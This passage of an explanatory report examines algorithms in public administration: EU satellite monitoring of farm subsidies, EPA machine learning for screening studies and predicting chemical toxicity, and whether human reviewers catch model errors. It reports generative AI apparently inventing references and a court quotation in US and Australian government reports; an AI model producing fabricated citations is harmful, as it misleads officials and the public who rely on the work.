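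The move towards the states could affect what happens after the model finds a violator. EPA led 8% of the inspections at large sites, but those inspections produced 23% of the formal actions and 28% of the penalties. EPA may have taken on the more serious cases. But if federal inspectors are also stricter, the same high score could lead to a fine when EPA inspects and a letter when a state agency does.

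## Satellite checks on farm subsidies in the European Union

Satellites let the European Union check every field for which farmers claim subsidies, whereas EPA's model picks a small number of hazardous-waste sites for inspectors to visit. Checking every farmer means that some who have broken no rule receive warnings, so EU law usually lets farmers correct or dispute a satellite result before they face a penalty.

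The Common Agricultural Policy pays farmers, largely by the hectare, to support their incomes or reward environmental practices. National or regional paying agencies handle the claims. The European Union (2026) requires every member state to run an Area Monitoring System, which Regulation 2021/2116 defines as regular and systematic observation of farming using data from the EU's Sentinel satellites or other data of at least equal value. The system had to be fully working by January 2024. Agencies may stop on-the-spot checks of any payment conditions that the system monitors.

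### From images to a coloured flag

In an invented example, Jonas Meyer receives a payment if he mows a small meadow by the end of August. He applies by marking the meadow's boundary and what grows there on an online map that the agency has partly filled in. Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the meadow every few days, and Sentinel-1 satellites scan it with radar. Software collects the readings from inside the boundary into a season-long series.

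Crops differ in when they turn green, ripen and leave bare soil, so a machine learning model can learn to recognise them from parcels where the crop is known. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, covers this use in *Technical guidance on the decision to go for substitution of OTSC* (Devos, Lemoine and colleagues, 2018), written for an earlier monitoring scheme. The JRC's *Data analytics* describes machine learning that produces "markers", signals that confirm what a farmer declared.

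According to Sinergise's *Area Monitoring Service*, a description of a commercial product, the company takes parcel boundaries and crop types from farmers' applications, which cover a million parcels or more. Such declarations could make better training labels than a welfare agency's old investigations, because they cover everyone who applied. Some farmers misstate their crops, but a model can still be trained well with a few wrong labels if most are right.

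Detecting mowing may need only a written rule. A common measure of greenness, NDVI, compares the near-infrared light that plants reflect strongly with the red light they absorb:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

If Jonas's uncut grass reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red, its NDVI is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. After mowing, the figures might be 30% and 10%, which gives an NDVI of 0.5. Software could record a mowing whenever NDVI falls by at least 0.25 between two clear images. EU rules encourage automation but don't prescribe a method, so one country may use a trained model while another uses a threshold like this one.

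The software then compares the result with the conditions for the payment. In Ireland, according to gov.ie's *Area Monitoring System (AMS)*, a green flag means the parcel complies, a yellow one means the result is inconclusive, and a red one means the parcel does not comply and the farmer may lose money. The JRC's *System architecture* recommends following up inconclusive parcels with photographs, sharper images or field visits. An inconclusive category is useful, and the DWP's model for advances lacked one because it had only two groups.

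### What a ten-metre pixel misses

Sentinel-2's sharpest images have pixels 10 metres across. Jonas's meadow measures 50 by 60 metres, so if it lines up with the pixel grid it covers 5 × 6 = 30 pixels. The pixels along the edge are unreliable because an image a few metres out of position mixes in light from the neighbouring track or crop. Removing the outer ring leaves 3 × 4 = 12 pixels.

Keeping the mixed pixels could hide the mowing. Suppose each of the 18 edge pixels is half Jonas's cut grass, at 0.5, and half a neighbour's uncut grass, still at 0.8. Those pixels would read 0.65, and the average for the whole meadow would be:

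(12 × 0.5 + 18 × 0.65) / 30 = 0.59

NDVI would then appear to have fallen by 0.21 when it really fell by 0.30. Under the 0.25 rule, the software would classify Jonas's field as unmown. The 12 inner pixels give the right answer, but with so few of them, a tree's shadow or a parked trailer affects the average more.

Narrow parcels suffer most, even when they are large. The table assumes that each parcel lines up with the grid.

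| Parcel | Area | All pixels | Pixels left without the outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 m | 1 hectare | 100 | 64 |
| 40 × 250 m | 1 hectare | 100 | 46 |
| 20 × 500 m | 1 hectare | 100 | 0 |
| 50 × 60 m | 0.3 hectares | 30 | 12 |

The software is therefore more likely to give inconclusive or wrong results for farms with small or narrow fields. Technical guidance from the European Commission includes tests of how a parcel's area and shape affect monitoring. An agency could use such tests to decide in advance which parcels are too small to judge from Sentinel images.

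Cloud is another common problem, which Ireland's agriculture ministry calls a considerable challenge. If a satellite passes every five days and cloud hides the meadow on 70% of passes, the chance of getting no clear image in four passes is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Cloudy days tend to cluster, so the true chance would be higher. By the time the sky clears, the grass may have grown back. Radar works through cloud and can fill some gaps.

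Lawful farming can also look like a breach of the rules. A farmer might sow late after a wet spring, or grow two crops together in a field that the software expects to be uniform. The JRC's tests for whether a declared parcel is uniform can detect the second case. Rare crops are harder to check. EuroGeographics' *Use of Sentinel images for the new CAP monitoring system* (2023), slides from an EU-funded project, warned that there was too little training data for them. The slides also noted that there was no way to measure a method's reliability, and that people could not understand the results of AI methods.

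Sinergise concedes that Sentinel images are too coarse to provide the certainty that strict penalties require. The admission is credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest in presenting the technology well.

### Why the warning comes first

When the system detects a breach, the paying agency must tell the farmer, who can then amend the claim, withdraw the affected part or send more evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022) justifies this leniency on the grounds that sanctions are not needed as a deterrent when the agency checks every claimant.

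When false claims are more likely to be caught, smaller penalties can deter them. Suppose a farmer claims €1,000 too much, and inspectors visit 5% of farms and always spot the excess. The farmer keeps the money 95% of the time, so the penalty must be at least €19,000 to remove the expected gain (0.95 × €1,000 = 0.05 × €19,000). If satellites check every farm and catch 90% of false claims, a penalty of about €111 is enough. The smaller penalty also does much less harm to a farmer who is penalised by mistake.

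However, the farmer in this example pays no penalty after withdrawing in time. Claiming €1,000 too much and withdrawing whenever a warning arrives would still bring in €100 on average. The rules limit this tactic. Farmers can't amend a claim to avoid a breach once the agency has told them that it plans an on-the-spot check, and they can't use the procedure for breaches that satellites can't monitor and that are discovered in other ways. Regulation 2021/2116 also refers to corrections made in good faith.

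Each country sets a deadline for amendments, which must fall at least 15 days before the first payment. Warnings, amendments and extra evidence therefore normally come before any loss of money. A field visit can also take place before then and may prove the farmer right, but once the visit is announced, the farmer can no longer amend the claim. The agency can correct a claim itself if it tells the farmer and gives them a chance to object.

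Formal appeals come after the agency's decision and go through national procedures. EU law requires member states to have arrangements for examining complaints effectively, and the Commission can forward complaints it receives to the country concerned.

Jonas's case shows a weakness in letting farmers correct their claims before penalties apply. His meadow covers 0.3 hectares, so at €200 a hectare he receives €60 a year for it. If the system wrongly reports that he did not mow, he may decide that €60 is not worth an afternoon of collecting evidence, and withdraw the meadow from his claim. He avoids a penalty but loses money he was entitled to. The agency's records then wrongly show that the satellite found an error and Jonas corrected it. If the agency later trains a model on these records, his meadow could become an example of unmown grass.

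Agencies must tell farmers about breaches but do not have to tell them about inconclusive results. An early message about a yellow flag would give Jonas time to collect evidence while the cut grass was still visible.

### Photographs as counter-evidence

A geotagged photograph records where it was taken and can show details too small for a ten-metre pixel. It works well as evidence of something that stays in place, such as a crop or a barn. Mowing is harder to prove, because a photograph taken three weeks later shows grass that has grown back. Jonas would need a photograph from the day he mowed, or other evidence such as a contractor's invoice.

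Some payment conditions can be checked only with photographs, which the farmer must supply. If the agency receives no photograph, it must treat the condition as unmet. This is less severe than the practice in Michigan, where the unemployment agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud, but a farmer who struggles with a smartphone could still lose a payment despite having done the work.

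The original rules would have required countries to bring at least 70% of the payment schemes with conditions that could be checked only with photographs into the system before 2027. Farmers and governments objected. The European Commission's *The Commission continues to simplify the common agricultural policy for EU farmers* (2024) describes a preliminary survey in which half of the respondents who applied for support did not use mobile devices to send such photographs. About half of those who did had problems. They found the task time-consuming or difficult, or got no feedback on whether a picture was accurate.

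The European Commission responded by making photographs voluntary for member states and dropping the 70% target. Its *Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2022/1173 der Kommission* (2022), in the German text that applies from January 2026, still treats a condition as unmet if the photograph is missing. Governments can therefore choose whether to use photographs, but farmers must send them in countries that still rely on them. An agency could address much of the objection by confirming straight away whether a photograph is usable.

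Farmers should also be able to see the agency's evidence, as the EuroGeographics slides recommend. An EU provision gives farmers access to relevant data about their land so that they can apply accurately, but it does not mention disputes. There is little reason to keep the evidence secret. Sentinel images are free to the public, and agencies already have to tell farmers which conditions the system monitors. Mowing is the easiest way to pass a check for mowing, so seeing the evidence would do little to help farmers cheat.

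### Measuring the system's mistakes

Each member state has to test its system every year and report to the Commission by 15 February. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2022), as originally adopted, requires the test to use a representative sample of parcels. Staff visit each sampled parcel or study images good enough to establish what is on the ground, and check every condition of every payment claimed there. Like a control sample of benefit claims, the test can reveal missed breaches as well as false alarms. Few of the welfare agencies described earlier had a test as good as this.

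The figures that countries must report are less helpful to farmers. One is the number of hectares affected by incorrect decisions, whether or not they came from the monitoring system. An error of 200 hectares could mean that an agency paid for 200 ineligible hectares or refused 200 eligible ones, and the 2022 rules do not require separate totals.

Countries also count the parcels where the system found a breach and those that still failed after the deadline for amendments. If the system flagged 1,000 parcels and 200 still failed after the deadline, the other 800 would include parcels where the farmer withdrew a bad claim and parcels where the farmer proved the system wrong. Only the latter would be false alarms. Agencies could calculate the system's precision with little extra work by recording why each warning ended.

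Member states assess themselves, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/148* (2026) requires the European Commission to request an action plan if a serious deficiency appears for a second year without improvement. The regulation also reflects a decision to merge this assessment with those of the parcel map and the application system. Merging them saves work and makes some sense, since an error in the map can make a correct satellite reading look like a breach. But it would be a loss if the merged reports made it harder to tell which system was at fault.

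The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, publishes a better-known error rate. According to The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*, it was 3.6% for the whole EU budget in 2024, with a confidence interval of 2.6% to 4.6%, down from 5.6% in 2023. This rate is a poor guide to how well the satellite checks work because it covers far more than farming and measures errors in money that was paid out. It would hardly change if agencies wrongly refused thousands of small claims.

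### Who bears the cost

Most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the farmer, who loses time and perhaps a payment. The penalty can exceed what the field earns. Farmers who receive support must also meet certain environmental and other standards, and a breach can reduce their total payments, including those for other fields. The 2022 rules set a minimum reduction of 0.5%, instead of the usual 1%, for an unintentional breach that the monitoring system detects. Breaches with insignificant consequences carry no penalty. If Jonas received €20,000 a year, a 0.5% reduction would cost him €100 over a meadow that earns him €60.

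Regulation 2021/2116 rules out penalties if the farmer can show that they were not at fault, or if an authority's mistake caused the breach and the farmer could not reasonably have noticed the mistake. An out-of-date boundary on the agency's map might count as such a mistake. But farmers remain responsible for the accuracy of their applications, even the parts that the agency filled in, so the outcome may depend on whether they should have spotted the error. Avoiding a penalty also doesn't entitle them to keep money paid for land that was never eligible.

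When the system misses a breach, the EU budget pays money that was not due, and the member state has to recover it. For the fund that finances most direct payments, the state may keep 20% of what it recovers from farmers who broke the rules, unless its own authorities were responsible. On a recovered debt of €1,000, a government therefore keeps €200 only if it holds the farmer responsible. The money is meant to cover recovery costs and is a small incentive compared with Michigan's penalty fund, but it still gives governments a reason to blame farmers when the cause is unclear.

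The Commission can also make the member state pay by excluding some of its spending from EU funding, which is called a financial correction. For the payments covered here, it can do this only if the country's management systems have serious deficiencies, so one farmer's failure to meet a payment condition is not enough. The Commission first sends its findings to the government, which can argue that the problem is smaller than alleged and ask for conciliation lasting up to four months. The Commission then sets the amount based on how serious the deficiencies are and the financial damage to the EU.

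Wrongly refusing a farmer costs the EU nothing, because the money stays in its budget. A government that pays too many doubtful claims risks a financial correction, while one that refuses too many mainly faces complaints and appeals from farmers, who may have only €60 at stake. American food assistance treats the two errors more equally in one respect, because the federal error rate for each state counts underpayments as well as overpayments. The Commission could move in that direction by treating a high rate of wrongful refusals as a deficiency that needs an action plan.

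## Machine learning in official science

When a satellite check finds a problem with a farmer's claim, the paying agency has to tell the farmer, who can object. No one is notified when a model wrongly ranks a scientific study as irrelevant. The study goes unread, and an agency may set a pollution limit or clear a chemical without it.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses machine learning to pick out hazardous-waste sites to inspect, and also in the science behind its rules. Some of its models rank studies for staff to read, and others predict which chemicals are toxic. EPA is trying out generative AI on public comments. Elsewhere, official reports have cited studies that do not exist, apparently because someone used generative AI to write the reports.

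### Ranking studies for air-quality standards

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit common air pollutants, such as ozone, and to review each limit every five years. Staff first gather the relevant research in a report called an Integrated Science Assessment. Goldberg's list of systems EPA has deployed includes a machine learning tool that ranks studies for these reviews. EPA does not classify the tool as high-impact, so it is not subject to the extra duties that apply to the hazardous-waste model.

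An EPA poster (2019) describes some earlier methods. One of them, citation mapping, starts from papers that experts already know are relevant, finds others connected to them, and ranks the results by likely relevance. It can find papers that a keyword search would miss. EPA used it to find ecological studies, but not health studies, for an ozone assessment.

Of the papers that both citation mapping and a keyword search found, 60% were relevant, compared with 1.5% of those that only citation mapping found and 0.5% of those that only the keyword search found. A team short of time could miss many relevant papers by reading only those that both methods found. For example, if both methods found 500 papers and the keyword search alone found another 20,000, the first group would include 300 relevant papers and the second 100, a quarter of the 400 relevant papers in the two groups.

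EPA's poster also covers SWIFT-ActiveScreener, software that uses machine learning to help staff screen titles and abstracts. With tools like this, staff mark some abstracts as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from their marks and moves papers similar to the relevant ones to the front of the queue. Relevant papers come up often at first and then become scarce, and the team has to decide when to stop screening.

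### When to stop reading

In an invented example, a team has 20,000 papers, reads the 6,000 that the software ranks highest, and finds 380 relevant ones. The last 200 papers it read were all irrelevant, but that doesn't show that it can safely stop. If 1% of the remaining papers were relevant, a run of 200 irrelevant ones would still occur about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), and the team would miss 140 relevant papers among the 14,000 it hasn't read.

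A random check gives better evidence. The team picks 1,000 of the unread papers at random, reads them and finds nothing relevant. Let p be the share of unread papers that are relevant. The chance that 1,000 random papers include no relevant ones is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The team can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of the 14,000, or about 42 papers, are relevant. Its recall could then be as low as 380 out of 422, or 90%.

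The result is worse if the check turns up even a few relevant papers.

| Relevant papers in the random 1,000 | Best estimate of papers missed | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Lowest recall at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 42 | 90% |
| 1 | 14 | 66 | 85% |
| 3 | 42 | 109 | 78% |
| 5 | 70 | 147 | 72% |

To show that recall was at least 95%, the team would have to read about 2,100 randomly chosen papers and find none relevant. That is a third as many again as it has already read, so a team may reasonably accept a weaker standard. It should choose the standard before it starts, because once it has seen the results it can always find a reason to stop.

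Recall counts every paper equally, but some matter more than others. Suppose 95 of the 380 papers found, or 25%, report harm at pollution levels below the current limit. If all 42 missed papers also reported such harm, the true share would be 32%. The missed papers may well be similar to each other, because the software gives low ranks to papers that differ from those already found. If a research group uses unfamiliar terms for the same illness, all its papers could be ranked near the bottom.

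A team without the software would probably not read all 20,000 papers closely either. It might use narrower search terms, miss papers as a result and never check how many. Ranking the papers with the software and publishing a random check could be more reliable.

EPA uses similar tools for assessing chemicals. One of its officials, Kristina Thayer, told a National Academies workshop that the agency had adopted many machine learning applications for screening studies. *AI tools used in EPA's Systematic Review Process* (Watford, 2025) reported that EPA was also investigating generative AI for harder tasks, including study evaluation. A tool that judges study quality could make a different kind of error by underrating a good study, so that it reaches the scientists but counts for too little.

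Goldberg traces a plan for screening studies by quality to EPA's October 2025 AI strategy, but *EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025) contains no such plan. A blog post from the cloud company AWS is better evidence. AWS helped EPA build prototypes in 2024 to assist scientists in evaluating studies. The prototypes displayed confidence scores and marked the answers that a person had reviewed. Those marks would be worth keeping in any final version because they show later readers which answers nobody had checked.

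### Predicting which chemicals are toxic

The National Academies' *Transforming EPA Science to Meet Today's and Tomorrow's Challenges* (2023) notes that animal tests for toxicity are slow and expensive. EPA has thousands of chemicals to consider, and its ToxCast programme runs quick laboratory tests, many on cells, to see how chemicals affect biological processes. Models then use the results to predict which chemicals would harm an animal or a person.

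Denney (2022), in *Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Compliance*, describes one method, linear discriminant analysis. If x₁, x₂ and so on are a chemical's results in the different tests, the model calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Training sets the weights w so that the scores of known toxic and non-toxic chemicals differ as much as possible relative to the spread within each group. EPA can then send the highest-scoring chemicals for fuller testing first. The urgency of a test also depends on how many people come into contact with the chemical. Maslin lists a separate EPA model that estimates human exposure to pollution.

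Other tools need no new laboratory work. OPERA predicts a chemical's properties from its structure, and a method called read-across fills gaps in the data on one chemical with results from similar ones. But similar chemicals can behave differently. Hexane can damage the nerves, while heptane, which has one more carbon atom, is much less harmful to them. Cell tests can also miss hazards like hexane's, because most of the damage comes from a substance that the body makes from hexane, and cells in a dish may not make it.

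To validate a model, researchers run it on chemicals they kept out of its training data and compare its predictions with known results, usually from animal tests. A model could predict hormonal effects well and liver damage badly, so each type of effect needs its own recall and false-positive rate, and a single accuracy figure for ToxCast as a whole would not be meaningful. Even the separate rates may not apply to new chemicals. Companies have to test pesticides extensively, so pesticides are well represented among the chemicals with good animal data, and a model that works on them could do worse on a new industrial solvent.

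Further testing usually corrects a false positive, but a false negative may never be corrected, because chemicals the model doesn't flag are a low priority for testing. Suppose 500 of 10,000 untested chemicals are toxic, and a model has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. It would flag 400 toxic chemicals and 950 harmless ones. Testing those 1,350 would clear the 950, but the 100 toxic chemicals the model missed would remain among the 8,650 it didn't flag. If EPA tested a random 500 of the 8,650, it could expect to find about six toxic ones and could estimate how many remained.

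Denney cites an estimate that ToxCast could save the government $980,000 for every toxic chemical it identifies. He also warns that wrongly ruling out a chemical could be deadly. The estimate would be more useful if it accounted for the cost of the toxic chemicals the models miss.

The harm from a false negative depends on what EPA does with a low score. Bergeson & Campbell report that in 2025 OPERA and read-across became more prominent in EPA's screening-level assessments and in identifying data gaps. If a low score only moves a chemical down the queue for testing, the immediate result is delay. But EPA's press secretary said the agency was looking at AI to streamline reviews of new chemicals and inform its risk evaluations, according to E&E News' *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews*. American companies generally don't have to run toxicity tests before they submit a new industrial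 chemical for review, so a prediction may be some of the best evidence EPA has, and a false negative could put a toxic product on the market.

EPA policy requires a person to verify every conclusion that AI generates, according to EHN's *EPA eyes artificial intelligence to speed up chemical safety reviews*. A prediction that a chemical is safe is much harder to verify than a quotation or a date, because an official can't confirm it without test results, and EPA usually wants a prediction because it lacks those results. EHN also reports researchers' concern that models built on companies' private data are difficult for others to reproduce.

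### Public comments and pesticide studies

American agencies generally must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. EPA's Denver office is piloting generative AI that summarises comments and drafts replies, and the agency is preparing another tool to find "substantive material" in comments. According to Goldberg, EPA does not consider the Denver pilot high-impact because its output is not the "principal basis" for decisions. The pilot could still affect a decision if a summary omitted an objection that would have changed an official's mind.

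Other agencies also use AI on public comments. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral about a proposal, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Neither approach suits the most valuable comments. A toxicologist might write that she supports a proposed limit but that the agency has misread the dose in its main study. Recording her as a supporter would be accurate but would leave out her point about the dose, the only part of her letter that could improve the rule.

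Agencies need some help with the volume of public comments. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, describes how Southern California's air authority received over 20,000 AI-generated comments opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances, and then rejected the plan. Software that grouped near-identical comments would save staff time at little risk, provided someone read one comment from each group and any that differed.

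EPA is also preparing a tool to extract data from pesticide registration documents so that staff can compare submissions consistently. An extraction error could be serious. If the highest dose that did not harm an animal is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, scientists might divide it by 100 and treat 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day as safe for people. If the tool recorded the 5 as 50, the dose treated as safe would be ten times too high.

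Skerry argues that checking a rulemaking record compiled by AI would probably take longer than having experts compile it. She is probably right about finding omissions, because that requires searching the literature again. But an official can check an extracted dose in seconds if the software links to the page it came from. The pesticide tool is therefore easier to defend than a tool that screens studies for relevance.

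The Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini draft whole rules. Skerry quotes its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, as saying that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we don’t even need a very good rule". EPA's internal rules for generative AI are more cautious. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA Develops New AI Tool to Aid Staff, Not Decide Policy*, they ban "decision making" and require staff to disclose AI's help, but allow "policy development and analysis". An official who discloses AI's help can therefore accept an AI-written analysis without changes and still comply with the rules, even if the decision rests largely on that analysis.

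### References to studies that don't exist

In May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published the *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that several of the studies it cited did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written a paper that the report attributed to her. The Washington Post found that at least 21 of the 522 footnotes had dead links, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). Some of those links may have pointed to real papers that have since moved, so the figure is not a count of invented studies.

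The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government replaced the report with a corrected version. Officials said that its substance was unchanged.

Deloitte Australia made similar mistakes in a 2025 report for the country's employment department. The department had hired it for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers for missing appointments and other obligations. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed references to work that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of generative AI, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations stood.

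Outsiders found the errors in both cases, after publication. Deloitte lost some money because it was under contract to a client that could ask for a refund, but nobody had similar leverage over Kennedy's commission. The claim that the conclusions survived offers limited reassurance. If an author can delete a reference without changing the conclusion, the conclusion never depended on that reference, and readers can't tell which of the remaining references it does depend on.

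Kennedy's department again cited faulty references in 2026, when it rewrote the terms of its grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. The new terms favoured programmes that promoted abstinence and "body literacy". The documents cited seven articles, of which two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named. Someone could have checked all seven in perhaps an hour. In September 2026 a federal judge, Christopher Cooper, temporarily blocked the changes, calling them "likely arbitrary and capricious".

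The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) goes further than the judge did in the passages the article quotes. Judge Cooper called invented references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not need to decide whether anyone had used AI. References invented by a person would not have helped the department's case either. The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* quotes another of his criticisms, that the department had given no explanation or evidence for requiring abstinence-only programmes everywhere. The department might have lost on that point alone.

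An invented reference is one of the easier errors to catch, because anyone can look for the paper. It takes longer to discover that a real study does not support the claim it is cited for. Techdirt says a 2025 report on Covid vaccines that Kennedy sent to Congress misused real studies in this way. An omitted study is even harder to notice, because readers have no reference to look up.

### Peer review and requests for correction

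An independent committee of scientists advises EPA on its air-quality limits and reviews the evidence behind them. Its members are more likely to notice one missing well-known paper than 42 missing obscure ones, and they can't tell from a list of references where staff stopped reading. EPA could help them spot omissions by giving them the search terms, the stopping rule, the results of the random check and a sample of the rejected papers.

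The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000, lets affected people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. An invented reference or a miscopied dose suits such a request, because the applicant can point to the error and supply the right answer. An applicant could also argue that a summary was unbalanced because it omitted relevant studies, but would first have to find those studies.

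The Act is also weak. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the Act gives people no legally enforceable right to correct information. EPA normally treats a correction request about a proposed rule as a comment on the rule, so the applicant may gain little by using the Act.

### What belongs in the rulemaking record

Federal agencies have to disclose the technical studies and data behind a rule so that people can comment on them, and courts apply this requirement to computer models too. In a February 2026 article on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Skerry argues that an agency relying on AI must likewise explain and justify its method. That might include details such as how the agency prompted the system and how staff checked its answers.

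The Clean Air Act is more specific for air-quality limits, requiring EPA to summarise both its data and the method it used to obtain them. This requirement most naturally covers how staff searched the literature and when they stopped. Because staff did not read papers ranked below the stopping point, the ranking tool excluded those papers in practice. EPA might reply that the tool only determined the reading order, but that would be a fair answer only if staff had read every paper.

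Disclosure is the control most likely to expose a selection error, because it lets people outside the agency search for missing papers. It would work best if EPA published the ranked list, including the papers nobody read. Researchers could then check the list for their own work and other studies they know. Titles and rankings contain no personal data or trade secrets, and a polluter could hardly use them to avoid detection, so EPA has little reason to keep them secret.

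Outsiders are still trying to find out where agencies use AI. EPA said in 2025 that it might use AI to help read and answer comments on "certain rulemakings" (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*). The agency was then rushing to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Environmental groups demanded a "detailed disclosure" of any AI used in that repeal, arguing that secrecy would break procedural law and remove a safeguard against error (Inside EPA, 2025, *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks*). Skerry describes lawsuits seeking similar information from the Department of Education and several other agencies.

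PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that PEER, which represents public employees working on the environment, and another group are challenging EPA's refusal to release its assessments of high-impact tools. Even if they win, they may learn nothing about the literature tool, because it isn't labeled high-impact.

### Courts and AI-assisted rules

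Judges must set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious, which usually means that the agency ignored something important or failed to explain itself. *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) raises the concern that judges can't assess reasoning they can't see. The explanation an AI model gives for its answer may not be the real reason for it.

Contractors add to this difficulty. Another article on Notice & Comment discusses SweetREX, a government tool for finding regulations to cut, which runs mainly on Google's Gemini. Agencies that use it probably don't fully know how Google trained the model, yet they are legally expected to account for how they reached their decisions.

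These objections are strongest when AI drafts the reasons for a rule or judges which regulations to remove. They matter less for a literature tool, because EPA's scientists can still explain what they concluded from the studies they read. The random check also works even if no one knows how the software ranks papers. A judge could ask whether EPA did one and what it found.

A court reviews the record that the agency compiled, which won't normally contain a paper that nobody at the agency read, so someone has to send the paper to EPA during the comment period. EPA must then respond if the paper is significant, and a court can examine the response. Under the Clean Air Act, people generally can't raise an objection in court that they failed to raise in their comments, so finding the paper after the comment period may not help. If EPA also relied on software to pick out substantive comments,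 a second sorting error could cause it to overlook the paper again.

No court appears to have ruled on whether an agency's use of AI makes a rule unlawful. Former officials told Bloomberg in August 2026 that rules made with AI risked being overturned, according to Lee. The closest decisions concern grants, including the one about teenage pregnancy.

The other decision came in May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts how two members of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The team used the answers to help cancel more than 1,400 grants. One was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, which ChatGPT flagged because the event had affected Black civil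 rights.

The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context, but the court held that the classifications were "the Government's own" because officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. It found that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection.

The same reasoning should apply to a literature-screening tool. EPA chooses the software, and its staff mark the examples the software learns from and decide when to stop reading. If a relevant study goes unread as a result, EPA should have to answer for the omission as its own. The court could attribute ChatGPT's classifications to the government because the lawsuit had revealed the prompts and answers. A challenge to an air-quality limit would need a similar record of which papers the software ranked low and which of those nobody read.

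## Whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

A court held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications of grants partly because officials had adopted them. Agencies often present this same step, where an official accepts or rejects the software's output, as their main safeguard. The DWP, HMRC and Sweden's Försäkringskassan all answered criticism by pointing out that a person makes the decision. That safeguard protects people only if the official notices when the software is wrong.

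### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of commission, such as stopping a benefit because of a mistaken flag, from errors of omission, such as missing a problem because no flag appeared. Selective adherence means following an output more readily when it fits what the reviewer already believes. Some reviewers show the opposite of automation bias, called algorithm aversion, and ignore useful output, often after seeing the system fail.

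Detecting either bias requires comparing officials who see the model's scores with officials who don't. Suppose Maria's agency takes 100 sound claims that its model has wrongly scored as high-risk, half of them from foreign applicants, and gives copies to two similar teams. The team without the scores refuses 5 claims from foreign applicants and 5 from the others. If the team with the scores refuses 15 from each group, the scores have caused 20 extra mistakes, which is automation bias. If it refuses 25 from foreign applicants and 5 from the others, the scores have also caused 20 extra mistakes, but all of them affect foreign applicants, which is selective adherence. With ordinary prejudice, the team without the scores would also have refused more foreign applicants than others.

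Earlier experiments on assessing teachers found selective adherence but no general automation bias. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. Judges may behave similarly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

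### Experiments with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a biased model. It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

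About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third got advice from a model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

Participants chose the applicant whom the AI strongly preferred only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the biased model as often as the fair one. Even this weak influence changed the outcomes. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the advantage for women, while the biased one turned it into an advantage for men and led to discrimination against Italians. A small influence has a large effect if it always favours the same group. If advice moves 5% of decisions towards men, 500 women lose out in 10,000 choices between a man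 and a woman.

The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is less clear. In its detailed results, the biased model made participants as a whole less biased against men, and only male participants became biased against women, which hints at selective adherence. The report contradicts itself on nationality, stating in one passage that the biased model swayed Italians more than Germans and in another that it swayed Germans more. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

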